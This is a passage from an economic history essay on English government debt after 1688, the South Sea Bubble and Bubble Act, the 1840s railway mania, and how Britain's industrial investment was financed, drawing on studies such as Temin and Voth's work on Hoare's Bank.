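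Stasavage tested whether party control of Parliament affected government interest rates, using 31 observations between 1690 and 1730. After adjusting for inflation, the amount borrowed, lottery prizes and a downward trend, Whig control of each house was associated with a rate 1.04 percentage points lower (standard error 0.30). A complete change from Whig to Tory control of both houses would thus raise the rate by about two points. Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, also finds a break in both borrowing costs and Bank share prices in 1715, when the Whigs began a long period of unchecked power. The size of the Whig majority explains the movements better than a single break in that year.

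Control of Parliament changed only a few times in these decades, so it is hard to separate the effect of the party in power from that of other circumstances. The 2002 regression has no separate variable for war, and the Whigs won less than two years after the peace of 1713. The events of 1710 are better evidence because England was at war both before and after the Tories won. They suggest that lenders cared who controlled Parliament, and that the constitution of 1689 had not been enough to reassure them.

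### Interest rates before 1688

The Corporation of London, which governed the City of London, borrowed from rich Londoners long before the Revolution. Its account books list 2,184 loans from 1,203 lenders between 1638 and 1683, totalling almost £920,000. The loans were unsecured. The lenders included merchants, gentlemen and many widows, and more than a quarter of them also had accounts with Edward Backwell, one of London's leading bankers. Since lenders could choose between the City and a bank, the City's rate is a reasonable guide to what a trusted borrower paid.

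The City paid about 7.5% in 1640, 6% in 1651 and 4% by about 1680, when its rate briefly matched Holland's. The decline was interrupted in 1672, the year of the Stop of the Exchequer, when the rate rose to 6%, but it soon began to fall again. Economic historians estimate that the City's rate fell by about one point for each one-point fall in Holland's. The City's bonds also became easier to sell, which narrowed the gap with Holland by about another point. Both r and l in the equation above were falling in London well before Parliament gained control of the Crown's debt.

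The City's borrowing also gives a rare measure of how much lenders valued having a specific tax pledged to repay them. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament set aside a tax on coal to pay for rebuilding. In 1672 and 1673 the City raised some loans on the coal tax and similar amounts on its reputation alone. In the year after the Stop of the Exchequer, the interest rate on loans backed by the tax was about half a percentage point lower. The difference shrank and then disappeared during 1673, which suggests that lenders valued the pledge mainly when they were frightened.

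This series has flaws. A legal limit of 6% on interest, in force from 1651, probably held the City's rate down for some years, though it cannot explain a fall to 4%. More seriously, the City defaulted in 1683 on debts of about £617,000. People who had lent to it at 4% two years earlier had badly misjudged the risk, so the lowest rates probably make safe borrowing look cheaper than it was.

English interest rates began to fall decades before 1688, following a fall in Holland. The Crown had not benefited because lenders did not trust the king. This fits both Cox's evidence and Sussman and Yafeh's. After 1688 the government could borrow far more and for much longer, but the general price of capital in England did not suddenly drop.

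### What cheap government debt meant for private firms

Suppose a merchant borrows at 6% and the government at 10%, because lenders fear the government will default. If Parliament then makes the government as safe a borrower as the merchant, the government's rate falls to 6%, but the merchant still pays 6%. A fall in the government's default premium (d) doesn't lower anyone else's interest rate; only a fall in the underlying rate (r) helps all borrowers.

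The English government's borrowing rate seems to have fallen relative to private rates after the Revolution of 1688. In a survey of the evidence, the economic historian Quinn reports that the government paid four percentage points more than private borrowers during the war of 1688–1697, and slightly less than they did between 1698 and 1705. Private borrowers did not benefit. One London bank, Child's, lent at an average of 4.55% in the 1680s and charged more after the Revolution, so part of the gap may have closed because private rates rose.

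Higher private rates could mean that merchants wanted to invest more and bid against one another for loans, or that the government was taking savings that would otherwise have gone to them. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether total business investment rose or fell, and Quinn notes that nobody has been able to construct a measure of it.

Legal limits on interest make private rates even harder to interpret. Private lenders could not charge more than 6%, or 5% from 1714, while the government had paid up to 14%. A bank that cannot raise its rate will turn away riskier customers when money is scarce, as Hoare's Bank in London may have done. Private credit might then become scarce without any rise in interest rates.

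Another test is whether the return on property fell after 1688. If owners had feared confiscation before then, they would have demanded a high return on anything the Crown could seize, and the return should have fallen once they felt safe. The economic historian Gregory Clark examined returns on land, houses and other assets that charities held between 1540 and 1837 and found no such fall. Cox objects that a greedy king was unlikely to target charities. Cox considers investment in roads and rivers a better test, because developers needed permission from the Crown or Parliament and could lose it.

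Investment in these projects jumped. The economic historian Dan Bogart's figures show that investors completed about as much work between 1695 and 1709 as in the 85 years before the Revolution. Average yearly investment rose from £5,000 in 1660–1688 to £11,600 in 1689–1749. Parliament now met regularly, and the share of all proposed laws that passed rose from 30% or less before the Revolution to 59% in 1701–1715, so developers had a better chance of getting permission and keeping the proceeds. This probably mattered more than cheap credit. In the growth formula of Hausmann and colleagues, it is a fall in τ rather than in ρ. The sums invested were also tiny next to the growth in government debt, which averaged about £1.7 million a year between 1688 and 1720.

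North and Weingast also point to the growth of financial markets. Trading in short-dated securities rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s, and London had about 25 banks by the 1720s. But like trading in VOC shares, this trading did not itself pay for new capital. Outside London there were no more than a dozen banks as late as 1750, by which time the government's borrowing rate had fallen to about 3%. Merchants outside London could borrow on bills of exchange, but few manufacturers there had a bank they could ask for a loan.

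### The long gap before the Industrial Revolution

The timing of English growth fits poorly with the claim that cheaper government debt accelerated it. Hodgson dates the first pickup in growth to around 1650 and the next acceleration to after 1760. On Crafts and Mills's trend lines, output per person grew more slowly after 1707, when the debt was growing fastest. North and Weingast themselves are cautious. They call secure contracts a necessary condition for a modern economy and admit that nobody has the evidence to show what would have happened to England if James II had kept the throne.

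Hodgson proposes a slower route from the debt to the Industrial Revolution. The wars after 1688 forced the government to build a system of taxes, bonds and banks, which gave landowners more reason to borrow against their property. Land was by far the largest form of wealth, but many families held it under inheritance rules that made it hard to sell or mortgage. About a quarter of England's arable land was common land, which nobody could pledge for a loan. The fastest progress in removing these restrictions began in the 1750s, which fits the date of the Industrial Revolution much better than 1688 does.

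On this account, industry benefited mainly because owners could borrow against their land to fund canals, mines and workshops, whatever interest the government paid on its own debt. Hodgson calls this a hypothesis. Historians know when Parliament changed the laws, but they have few figures on how much of their land owners pledged or how they used the money.

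## Joint-stock companies from the South Sea Bubble to the railways

For more than a century after 1720, English law made it hard to form a company whose shares investors could freely buy and sell. Britain industrialized despite this. Joint-stock companies later proved able to raise very large sums quickly to build railways. In 1847, shareholders put £44 million into building them, more than 7% of the country's output that year.

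### The South Sea scheme and the Bubble Act

In 1720 the South Sea Company, which already held a large part of the government's debt, offered to take over most of the rest. People who had lent to the government could swap their claims for the company's shares. For every £100 of debt it took over, the company could create shares with a face value of £100. If those shares sold for £200 on the market, a lender with £100 of debt would accept shares with a face value of £50, and the company could sell the other £50 for £100 in cash. A higher share price left the company with more shares to sell, so the directors tried to raise it by letting buyers pay in installments and lending them money against shares they already owned. The price rose from about £130 in January to nearly £1,000 in the summer, then fell below £200 by the end of the year.

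Hardly any of this money paid for new capital, because the scheme mostly exchanged one claim on the government for another. Still, the rising market encouraged promoters to launch other companies, which competed with the South Sea Company for savers' money. The government had tolerated companies that formed without its permission, but in June 1720, some months before the crash, Parliament passed the Bubble Act. The textbook *Critical Company Law* attributes the Act to the state's own stake in the South Sea scheme.

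The Bubble Act of 1720 required a company with transferable shares to have a charter from the Crown or its own act of Parliament. *‘Mr Morice is said to appear at the head’* points out that many people today wrongly assume the Act banned joint-stock companies altogether. The paper describes a slave-trading company that Morice, a London merchant, tried to set up that summer. He spread word of the project privately instead of advertising in newspapers, and heard from more than 50 potential investors, including the future prime minister Robert Walpole.

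### Canals, trusts and partnerships

Canal promoters would have needed Parliament's approval even without the Bubble Act, because their routes crossed other people's land. An act of Parliament let them force owners to sell. It also made the company a corporation, which could own property and go to court in its own name, and whose shareholders were not liable for its debts. The process was slow and expensive, and landowners or rival carriers could oppose a bill, but investors still funded a national network this way. By the early 1840s British canals had a capital of about £18 million, out of roughly £220 million for all corporations, according to a writer of the time cited in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

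Manufacturers and insurers did not need other people's land, so they had a weaker case for an act of Parliament. Some became unincorporated companies, which in law were large partnerships. The members signed a deed that divided the capital into shares, and trustees held the property on their behalf. The trust did not originate in commerce, and businesses began to adapt it only in the eighteenth century, as Simpson (2002) explains in *How the Corporation Conquered John Bull*.

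Some historians think this arrangement gave businesses what they needed, since it pooled capital, let members sell their shares and left management to a few people. Prosecutors hardly used the Bubble Act for most of the eighteenth century. According to *Critical Company Law*, chartered and unincorporated companies differed little once they were running, at least before 1720.

The unincorporated company had serious defects, though. Each member was personally liable for all its debts. A lawsuit might have to name every member, which was impractical when shares kept changing hands, and a hostile judge could declare the company illegal. In *Industrializing English Law*, Harris (2000) finds that the legal framework barely changed between 1720 and 1844, even though the Industrial Revolution transformed the economy and far less developed countries were adopting more permissive laws. Harris treats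 this as a discrepancy to explain, not as a sign that English businesses were content with the law.

Later estimates of British growth before the 1830s are lower than earlier ones, which makes it more important to know whether the Bubble Act held growth back. *A Shackled Revolution?* (McColloch, 2013) examines this question. The Act probably did little harm to canals, which could get acts of Parliament, or to workshops that a few partners could fund. It may have done more harm to businesses that were too large for a few partners to fund but could not expect Parliament's help. Historians cannot measure this loss because companies that were never formed left no accounts. The Act did not prevent industrialization, but nobody has ruled out that it slowed it down.

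### Free incorporation and limited liability

Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in 1825, during a boom in company shares. In *Political economy, interest groups, legal institutions, and the repeal of the Bubble Act* (1997), Harris argues that interest groups and the attitudes of judges mattered to the repeal, and that neither a change in public opinion nor the benefit to the public can explain it by itself.

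The repeal of the Bubble Act lifted the prohibition but did not make new companies corporations. From 1844 promoters could incorporate a company by registering it, without a separate act of Parliament, but shareholders remained liable for its debts. Laws of 1855 and 1856 made limited liability generally available. A shareholder with limited liability can lose no more than the full price of the shares, including any part not yet paid.

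These reforms came too late to explain the railway boom. Railway companies still needed their own acts to buy land, and those acts already limited their shareholders' liability. That protection attracted investors. In an 1848 passage that Odlyzko quotes, the *Economist* wrote that shareholders in failed joint-stock banks had faced unlimited debts, whereas railway shareholders risked only the amount of their shares and had solid property in return.

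### How a railway company raised its capital

The first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. A first boom in the mid-1830s led to lines that eventually cost about £75 million. One of them, the 112-mile London and Birmingham, cost about £5 million, more than a quarter of the capital of all British canals. The network grew from 208 miles in 1833 to 2,044 in 1843. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes this first boom as wildly speculative yet profitable for investors, which helps explain their behaviour in the 1840s.

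By 1844 harvests were good, trade had revived and the government could borrow at 3%. Established railways were raising their dividends. In *Boom and Bust*, William Quinn and John Turner (2020) attribute the second boom partly to low interest rates. They also point to the hundreds of new railway companies, which gave investors more shares to trade, and to buyers' ability to pay for those shares in instalments.

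A group that wanted to build a line published a prospectus and invited applications for shares. Successful applicants paid a deposit, usually 10%. By the end of November the promoters had to submit their plans, with a contract in which named subscribers promised three quarters of the capital. Parliament considered the plans the following year. If it approved the line, the directors demanded the rest of the money in installments, known as calls, as construction went on. Until Parliament passed the company's act, the original subscribers were liable for all its debts.

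Take a share of £50 on which the buyer has paid £5. If investors come to think a fully paid share is worth £55, the part-paid share is worth £10, and its holder has doubled the money on a 10% rise. If they come to think a fully paid share is worth £45, the holder has lost everything and still owes £45. Campbell (2010), in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*, expresses the relation as

P(full) = P(part) + U × e^(−rt)

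where P is the price of a share, U is the amount still to pay, r is the interest rate and t is the time until payment. This version leaves out dividends, because a line under construction paid none. Campbell checked the general formula against companies that had both kinds of share on the market at once and found that it fitted almost every pair.

Shares in new railways listed on the London Stock Exchange in 1845 beat the market by an average of 107% on their first day. Buyers had paid only part of the shares' face value, and Campbell calculates that the figure would have been 7% if they had paid in full. At the end of that year, 186 new companies on the exchange had shares with a face value of £158.0 million, equal to 29% of a year's GDP, but investors had paid only £15.6 million, enough to fully fund about 18 of the companies.

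Shareholders did not always keep their promise to pay. If a shareholder left a call unpaid for two months, the company could sue, or take back the share and sell it. One early railway took back 8,000 of its 12,000 shares before construction began. In the 1840s, about 19% of the money due remained unpaid after four months when the share was worth less than the call, compared with 8.5% in other cases. Some investors paid only when it benefited them, but most paid even when defaulting would have cost them less.

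### How fast spending rose

The figures below come from Odlyzko, with the shares of GDP and the other investment worked out from the same tables.

| Year | Miles authorized | Railway investment | Share of GDP | All other investment | Miles open | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8m | 1.0% | £22.2m | 2,044 | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0m | 1.0% | £25.0m | 2,148 | £2,328 |
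| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1m | 2.4% | £32.9m | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0m | 5.2% | £39.0m | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9m | 7.3% | £44.1m | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1m | 5.7% | £37.9m | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1849 | | £24.8m | 4.2% | £35.2m | 6,032 | £1,890 |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1m | 2.5% | £33.9m | 6,621 | £1,918 |

Railway investment roughly doubled each year for three years, and by 1847 it was close to the national government's entire budget of about £50 million. Private investors supplied practically all of the railway investment. Britain's total investment rate rose from about 6% of GDP in 1844 to nearly 15% in 1847, but 1844 was a low starting point after a long depression, and the rate had been about 10% in 1839. Historians' estimates of GDP for these years differ. Using older estimates, Campbell puts railway investment at 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and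 4.7% in 1848.

Share prices had begun to fall long before spending did. Odlyzko's index fell by 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. A broader index in Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012) peaked in August 1845 and fell by 66% to its low in April 1850. Railway investment still more than tripled between 1845 and 1847, because subscribers had already promised the money.

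Parliament authorized almost 9,800 miles of new line between 1844 and 1848. By 1852 the network had grown by about 5,300 miles, a little more than half of that. Odlyzko puts the share at about 60%, but his total of almost 12,000 miles seems to include the 2,000 already open in 1843.

### Why the spending stopped

In October 1848, several leading railway companies announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction. Historians have four main explanations for the end of the boom. The country may have run out of savings, investors may have been unable to meet the calls on their shares, the Bank of England may have made borrowing too expensive, or railways may have stopped looking profitable.

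Critics at the time worried mostly about a shortage of savings. *The Times* asked in July 1845 where all the money would come from, and during the financial crisis of 1847 it described a struggle for survival between railways and trade. But as railway spending rose, other investment also rose, from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, while wholesale prices increased by only a fifth. This suggests that railways were not crowding out other investment. The yield on long-term government bonds also stayed close to 3% for most of the period, whereas a serious shortage of long-term savings should have pushed it up.

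Railways may well have made it harder to get short-term credit, such as a three-month loan to a cotton merchant. A parliamentary committee listed the scale of railway spending among the causes of the 1847 crisis, and the investment totals may not capture the stocks of goods that merchants bought on credit. But the crisis eased once the government let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes, even though this could not have created any savings. Railway companies still spent £33 million in 1848.

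The calls did push down share prices. Campbell examined 971 calls between 1843 and 1850 and compared each company's share price with the overall railway market. The shares did worse than the market by an average of 9.7% in the week of a call, but by 4.7% over the five weeks around it. This suggests that part of the fall was temporary, as shareholders sold some shares to pay for others. Many people in the 1840s expected prices to recover once the companies stopped asking for money. By 1850 investment was back to its 1845 level, but prices were still near their lowest point, so the calls cannot account for most of the lasting fall.

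Monetary tightening fits the timing of the market's first sharp fall. The Bank of England raised its interest rate by half a percentage point in October 1845, around the time investors heard about the Irish potato blight, and prices then plunged, according to the investment firm Winton (2018). Yet Parliament authorized a record mileage the next year. Tight money should also have hurt all kinds of companies, but most of the trouble was specific to railways. *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (Campbell 2010) compares an index of established railways with an index of twenty large companies in other industries, such as banks, canals and docks. From August 1845 to the end of 1850, the railway index fell by 58% and the other by less than 10%.

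The fourth explanation, falling returns, has the strongest support. Established railways paid average dividends of 4.3% on their paid-up capital at the start of 1843 and 7.2% in July 1847, but only 2.9% by the end of 1850, when new lines paid 1.9%. Revenue per mile fell 27% between 1845 and 1848 as companies opened track faster than traffic grew.

The errors Odlyzko lists explain almost all of the shortfall in returns. Official forecasts for the new lines put profits at about 7% of capital and running costs at 40% of revenue. At those rates, a line that cost £100 to build would take in £11.70 a year and keep £7. In practice, construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower than forecast, and running costs took half of revenue. With revenue 35% below forecast, the same line would cost £150, take in £7.60 a year and keep £3.80, a return of 2.5%.

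The effects of falling returns and burdensome calls are hard to separate completely, since shareholders who expect 2.5% will resent a call they would gladly pay if they expected 10%. But the companies that halted construction in 1848 did so amid worries about overexpansion, which suggests that poor prospects were the main reason. The calls and the Bank of England's actions affected when prices fell and how sharply. There is little evidence that Britain had run out of savings.

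### Whether investors could have known

Odlyzko argues that investors could have seen the collapse coming by mid-1846. British railways took in £6 million in 1845, and by Odlyzko's estimate the planned network would need about £60 million a year in revenue by the early 1850s to satisfy its shareholders. That was more than 10% of GDP, and as much as the national government collected in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

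Campbell thinks the prices were more reasonable. Adjusted for unpaid installments, shares in new railways sold at their peak for about 1.16 times their cost. Other companies' shares yielded 4.5%, so the new lines needed to pay about 5.2% on their capital to match that yield. Established railways were already paying more than that during the boom, and promoters promised an average of 7.9% in their prospectuses.

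The disagreement depends on whether one considers a single railway or all of them together. Investors could plausibly hope for a 5.2% dividend from any one railway, given what existing railways paid. That return was much less plausible for a network several times as large, whose lines would compete for the same passengers and coal. Campbell's evidence shows that investors paid sensible prices if recent profits were going to last, but Odlyzko gives good reasons why they could not.

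Railway investors were mostly wrong about how quickly the network would grow. They expected it to reach 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1851, but Britain did not reach 24,000 miles until the early 1920s.

### Who bore the losses

Popular accounts of the railway boom describe widows and clergymen who lost their savings. To find out who had put up the money, Campbell and Turner used Parliament's printed lists of people who had promised capital to new railways. The 1845 list has 24,844 investors, who promised £83.2 million. The 1846 list covers only those who subscribed £2,000 or more, and has 12,533 investors, who promised £121.4 million.

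Across both lists, merchants promised 31% of the capital, and gentlemen, officers and nobles promised 34%. Women and clergymen together accounted for 1.2%. The top 1% of investors promised almost a third of the total. Directors of established railways promised 15%, which is evidence against the theory that insiders used the boom to swindle the public.

Subscribers could sell their shares, however, so these lists cannot show who held them when prices fell. To find out, Campbell and Turner used the Great Western Railway's surviving shareholder lists for 1843, 1845 and 1848. They classed people who bought after February 1843 and still held shares in February 1848 as losers, and people who owned shares in 1843 and sold before 1848 as gainers. Losers outnumbered gainers. Merchants and other business people were more often gainers, while women had a 51% chance of being losers, compared with 42%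 for men. Inexperienced investors supplied little of the money for the new lines, but in this company at least they were more likely than others to have bought late.

The novelist Charlotte Brontë lost money on shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had originally cost £50, rose to £120, and were worth £20 by the end of 1849. That year, shareholders investigated several railways run by the company's chairman, George Hudson, and found that their accounts were false. Investigators found few major problems at most other companies, so fraud probably explains only a small part of the losses.

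The losses fell mainly on ordinary shareholders. Companies under pressure had borrowed at high interest and issued preference shares, which paid dividends before ordinary shares did. Nearly all of the lenders and preference shareholders did well, as did the shareholders of smaller lines that bigger companies had bought at high prices. The government had not paid for the railways, so it had no losses to cover.

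Defenders of the boom usually argue that Britain at least got its railways, a point that often comes up in debates about AI. Quinn, Turner and Odlyzko were less positive when Harford (2025) consulted them for *Are bubbles good, actually?* Parliament had approved competing lines with little attempt to limit them, so some of the money may have paid for track that a better plan would have left out.

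The collapse made capital harder to raise. Investors were reluctant to fund small railways, and larger ones had to rely more on preference shares and bonds. But the reluctance did not last. Investors paid for about as many miles of new railway in the 1860s as in the 1840s, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

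## How Britain's industrial investment was financed

By the 1840s, when railway companies were raising capital from thousands of shareholders, Britain had been industrializing for about eighty years. Earlier cotton mills and ironworks got little of their money from outside investors or banks. National investment figures, the ledgers of a London bank and counts of bankers in thousands of parishes help to show how their owners financed them, and whether easier credit would have made industry grow faster.

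### How much investment rose

The economist W. Arthur Lewis wrote in 1954 that the central problem of development was to explain how a country that saved 4–5% of its income came to save 12–15%. In 1960 the economic historian Walt Rostow defined a takeoff partly by a similar rise in investment, from 5% or less of national income to more than 10%, and dated Britain's takeoff to 1783–1802. If saving has to rise that much in two decades, a good financial system looks like a precondition for growth.

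Britain's investment rate rose more slowly than Rostow claimed. *Debt into Growth* (Ventura and Voth, 2015) puts it at around 8% of GDP in 1760 and over 12% later in the Industrial Revolution. Crafts estimates about 6% in 1760, about 8% in 1801 and nearly 12% in 1831. On his figures, the rate took seventy years to double, and most of the increase came after Rostow's takeoff had ended.

All these numbers are rough, because historians have to piece them together from scattered records of buildings, ships and machines. Small errors in the starting rate can greatly change the estimated increase. If the investment rate eventually reached 12%, it doubled if it started at 6%, rose by half if it started at 8%, and rose by only a fifth if it started at 10%.

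The growth of the capital stock is another measure of the same change. The table shows estimates by the economic historian Knick Harley, as Ventura and Voth report them. Productivity growth here means the growth in output not explained by increases in capital, labor and land. The last column gives a separate estimate of productivity growth, which Antràs and Voth calculated from wages, rents and returns on capital instead of from quantities. The difference between the last two columns gives some idea of the margin of error.

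| Period | Output | Capital | Labor | Productivity (Harley) | Productivity (Antràs and Voth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.0% a year | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.19% | 0.12% (from 1770) |
| 1801–1831 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 1831–1860 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.00% | 0.56% |

Capital grew no faster than output in any of these periods. Suppose the capital stock was worth three years' output. Growth in the stock of 1% a year would have required investing 3% of output on top of repairs and replacements, and growth of 2% would have required 6%. The whole acceleration would have required investment to rise by about three percentage points of GDP over two or three generations.

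### Building a factory out of profits

An early manufacturer could start small. A cotton spinner might rent part of a building, buy a few machines and add more when sales allowed. Even the most expensive ironworks of the time had less capital invested in it than the navy spent on one of its big warships.

Manufacturers also needed money to cover raw materials, wages and goods that customers had not yet paid for. Suppliers often covered some of this by selling on credit. A spinner who bought cotton on six months' credit and sold the yarn within four months could avoid putting any of their own money into cotton.

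For the rest, owners relied mostly on reinvested profits and on money from partners, relatives, friends and wealthy neighbors. Ventura and Voth conclude that outside finance contributed little to the Industrial Revolution. By a rough calculation, profits could have been enough. Cotton output rose 42-fold between 1780 and 1860, or about 4.8% a year. By Robert Allen's estimates, capital in manufacturing earned more than 10% a year, and later as much as 25%. If a mill's capital had to grow as fast as its output, an owner who earned 10% had to reinvest about half of the profit, and one who earned 25% about a fifth.

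This also fits Lewis's explanation of why saving rises. Lewis thought that people who live on profits save more than landlords or workers, so a country saves more when profits take a larger share of its income. In Britain, capital's share of income grew from 18% in 1770 to 45% in 1860. Much of the extra saving therefore probably resulted from industrial growth and could not have existed before it.

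High profits can also be a sign that credit was scarce. The best borrowers in Britain paid 5% or less, and a mill owner who earned 20% should have wanted to borrow as much as possible at that rate. Ventura and Voth consider this gap the clearest evidence that British finance served industry badly. The gap probably exaggerates the shortage, though, because profits included a reward for risk and for the owner's work as a manager, and the next mill might have earned less than the existing average. Some manufacturers surely went without loans they could have used well, but how many cannot be worked out from profit rates.

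### The customers of Hoare's Bank

The historian Michael Postan wrote in 1935 that England had plenty of savings but that the "conduits to connect them with the wheels of industry were few and meager". One of these conduits was Hoare's Bank, which grew out of a goldsmith's shop and moved into banking in London in the 1690s. Temin and Voth (2008), in *Private borrowing during the financial revolution*, used the bank's ledgers to study 1,065 loans it made to 721 borrowers between 1695 and 1724.

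The borrowers in the bank's ledgers include dukes, earls, merchants and people about whom nothing else is known. Nobles did not get lower interest rates. The bank's biggest customer was Marcus Moses, a diamond dealer from Hamburg, who borrowed £22,865 in 1707 while still owing £4,650, and another £6,780 the next year. If Moses had defaulted, the partners would have lost half of their capital. Women made up less than a tenth of borrowers, and their loans averaged £187, compared with £848 for all borrowers.

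The banks' ledgers seldom record what a loan was for, but Temin and Voth think that English banks mainly financed building, trade and upper-class spending, and perhaps improvements to farmland. They found few examples of banks helping to start new businesses or introduce new techniques.

The legal limit on interest, which fell from 6% to 5% in 1714, explains part of this. Hoare's charged the legal maximum on almost all of its interest-bearing loans. When the limit fell, the bank's rates fell by the same amount, and they did not follow the rate on government debt. Hoare's decided whom to lend to and how much instead of varying its rates, a practice economists call credit rationing.

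A lower limit on interest hurts small borrowers most. Checking a borrower costs a bank about the same amount, F, whether the loan is large or small. If the loan is V and the interest rate is r, the bank's profit is

r × V − F

and the smallest loan worth making is F ÷ r. Suppose it costs £1.20 to check a borrower. At 6%, a one-year loan breaks even at £20, and at 5% it has to be at least £24. Before 1714 plenty of people had borrowed £20 or less from Hoare's. Afterwards almost nobody did.

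| Years | Borrowers | Total lent | Share lent to the 20 largest borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1704 | 206 | £247,399 | 46% |
| 1705–1709 | 168 | £174,882 | 65% |
| 1710–1714 | 84 | £190,578 | 39% |
| 1715–1719 | 83 | £160,199 | 72% |
| 1720–1724 | 66 | £119,058 | 80% |

The share of loans that the bank made without security also fell, from 88% in 1710–1714 to 57% in the next ten years. The average loan shortened from 964 days to 672, much less time than a manufacturer would have needed to finance a building. People prominent enough to appear in standard biographical works had borrowed about twice as much as others before 1714, and they borrowed nearly three times as much afterwards.

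Temin and Voth attribute all of this to the new limit, and they find the same jump when they compare only the few years before and after it. But the number of borrowers had already halved before 1714, so the limit cannot explain why Hoare's had so few customers. A long war had also just ended, and the South Sea boom followed a few years later. The ledgers are good evidence that the limit shifted credit towards rich and well-known people, but weaker evidence of how much total lending it prevented.

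The 5% limit stayed in force through most of the Industrial Revolution, but it did not always restrict lending so tightly. In 1774, when government bonds yielded about 3.5%, Hoare's was lending at 4%, 4.5% and 5%. The limit was most harmful when the government was borrowing heavily.

### Whether war debt slowed industry

Britain was at war for more than half the years between 1692 and 1815, and its government debt grew from 5% of GDP to over 200%. In 1984 the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson argued that this debt explained why growth during the Industrial Revolution was so slow. He assumed that each pound the government borrowed displaced a pound of private investment. On that assumption, Britain could have grown twice as fast if it had stayed out of the wars with France that began in 1793.

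Critics, including Joel Mokyr in 1987, replied that a shortage of savings should have raised interest rates. Carol Heim and Philip Mirowski found that interest rates rose somewhat during the French wars but fell when adjusted for inflation. Gregory Clark's figures for the returns charities earned on their property show no effect of war.

There are two explanations for how the government could have borrowed so much without diverting money from private investment. Larry Neal pointed to foreign lenders, especially the Dutch, and to money that people moved out of continental Europe during the wars. Robert Barro argued that people saved more because they expected higher taxes later to pay for the debt.

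Credit rationing weakens the critics' argument because lenders that are short of funds refuse loans instead of raising rates. Temin and Voth (2005), in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution*, therefore used the yearly balance sheets of Hoare's bank from 1702 to 1862 to measure how much it lent. During the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), the bank told one client that it was not lending to anyone, whatever security they offered. It explained that the government had raised so many millions that the bank had to keep cash ready for depositors who wanted to buy government debt.

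The balance sheets suggest this was usual. Hoare's kept 29.5% of its assets in cash in wartime and 25.1% in peacetime. Because its lending grew over the whole period, Temin and Voth compared each year with the long-run trend, and found that lending was below trend in 68% of war years and 37% of peace years. Government bonds yielded about 0.6 percentage points more in wartime, and an increase of that size was associated with a 7–16% fall in lending.

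Temin and Voth estimate that when government debt was 1% higher, lending at Hoare's was 0.20–0.34% lower. They call this effect substantial, though smaller than Williamson's assumption that each pound of government borrowing displaced a pound of private investment. But his assumption is in pounds, while their estimate is in percentages. For example, if a government owes £100 million and banks have lent £10 million, a 10% rise in the debt is £10 million, while a 3% fall in bank lending is only £0.3 million. The evidence shows that war made bank loans harder to get, but not that government borrowing replaced anything close to an equal amount of private investment.

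The link to industry is weaker still. British industrial output averaged 6% below its own trend in the 35 war years when Hoare's lending was below trend, and 3.7% above in the 18 war years when lending was above trend. This is what one would expect if scarce credit did the damage, but also if the worst wars both reduced bank deposits and hurt industry in other ways, such as by closing export markets. Temin and Voth found that changes in Hoare's lending unrelated to government borrowing did not affect industrial output, which fits either explanation.

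Hoare's was one small bank with rich customers, close to the market in government debt, so the government's borrowing may have affected it more than it affected other lenders. Temin and Voth chose it because they knew of no other bank with comparable eighteenth-century records.

### How public debt might have helped industry

If manufacturers got almost nothing from banks or landowners, the government could not have taken much money away from them by borrowing. Ventura and Voth go further and argue that the debt sped up industrialization. In their account, government bonds drew the savings of the nobility out of farming, where they did little good:

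1. Landowners stopped investing in poor agricultural projects and bought government bonds, which paid more.
2. Farms and older industries then hired fewer workers, which held down wages throughout the economy.
3. Lower wages raised the profits of mill owners, who put those profits back into their businesses.

For this to work, government bonds had to pay more than farm improvements and less than manufacturing. There is fairly good evidence that they did. Clark estimates that enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, earned an average of 0.6% a year after costs between 1600 and 1830. The Duke of Northumberland spent nearly £1 million on estate improvements between 1847 and 1878 and earned a return of 2.5%, when government bonds paid more than 3%. Manufacturing paid far more than either farm improvements or bonds.

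The model behind the argument has two groups of investors. Nobles own the land and turn each unit of saving into one unit of capital. Capitalists own no land, but they have better technology and turn each unit into π units. The two groups do not lend to each other. Land receives a share λ of the economy's output and capital a share α. Nobles can also save out of their rents, so the capitalists gain ground only if their technology is good enough to make up for this, which requires

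π > 1 + λ ÷ α

Ventura and Voth illustrate the model with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4. At these values, the new technology has to be more than 1.5 times as productive as the old, and they set it at three times. Without government borrowing, the capitalists then end up with three quarters of the country's capital, but this takes a long time because they start with very little and can invest only their own profits.

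By the same equations, if nobles could lend to capitalists, all savings would go into the better technology, and the capital stock would eventually be almost twice as large. So even in this favorable account, public debt helped only because Britain lacked a working credit market, which would have served it much better.

Some of the history fits the model. Wages rose by only about 30% between 1760 and 1860, more slowly than output per person, and the nobility lost its dominant place among the rich. But fast population growth would also have held wages down. The model also treats war as a simple loss of output, which leaves out the many men taken on by the army and navy, whose recruitment should have pushed wages up.

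Timing is also a problem. Some great landowners held large amounts of government debt by 1750, including the Earl of Shelburne, who had 99% of his wealth in it when he died in 1751. But Ventura and Voth acknowledge that most landowners had not yet moved their money into bonds by then, and several of their examples date from the 1840s or later, when the debt had stopped growing. The mechanism may have helped industry after 1750, but it is hard to say by how much.

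Temin and Voth, in their study of crowding out, allow for a similar benefit. Customers may have been willing to leave money with a bank like Hoare's partly because they could move it into safe government bonds every few years. The wars that interrupted bank lending may therefore have helped banks grow in the long run.

### Country banks and local industry

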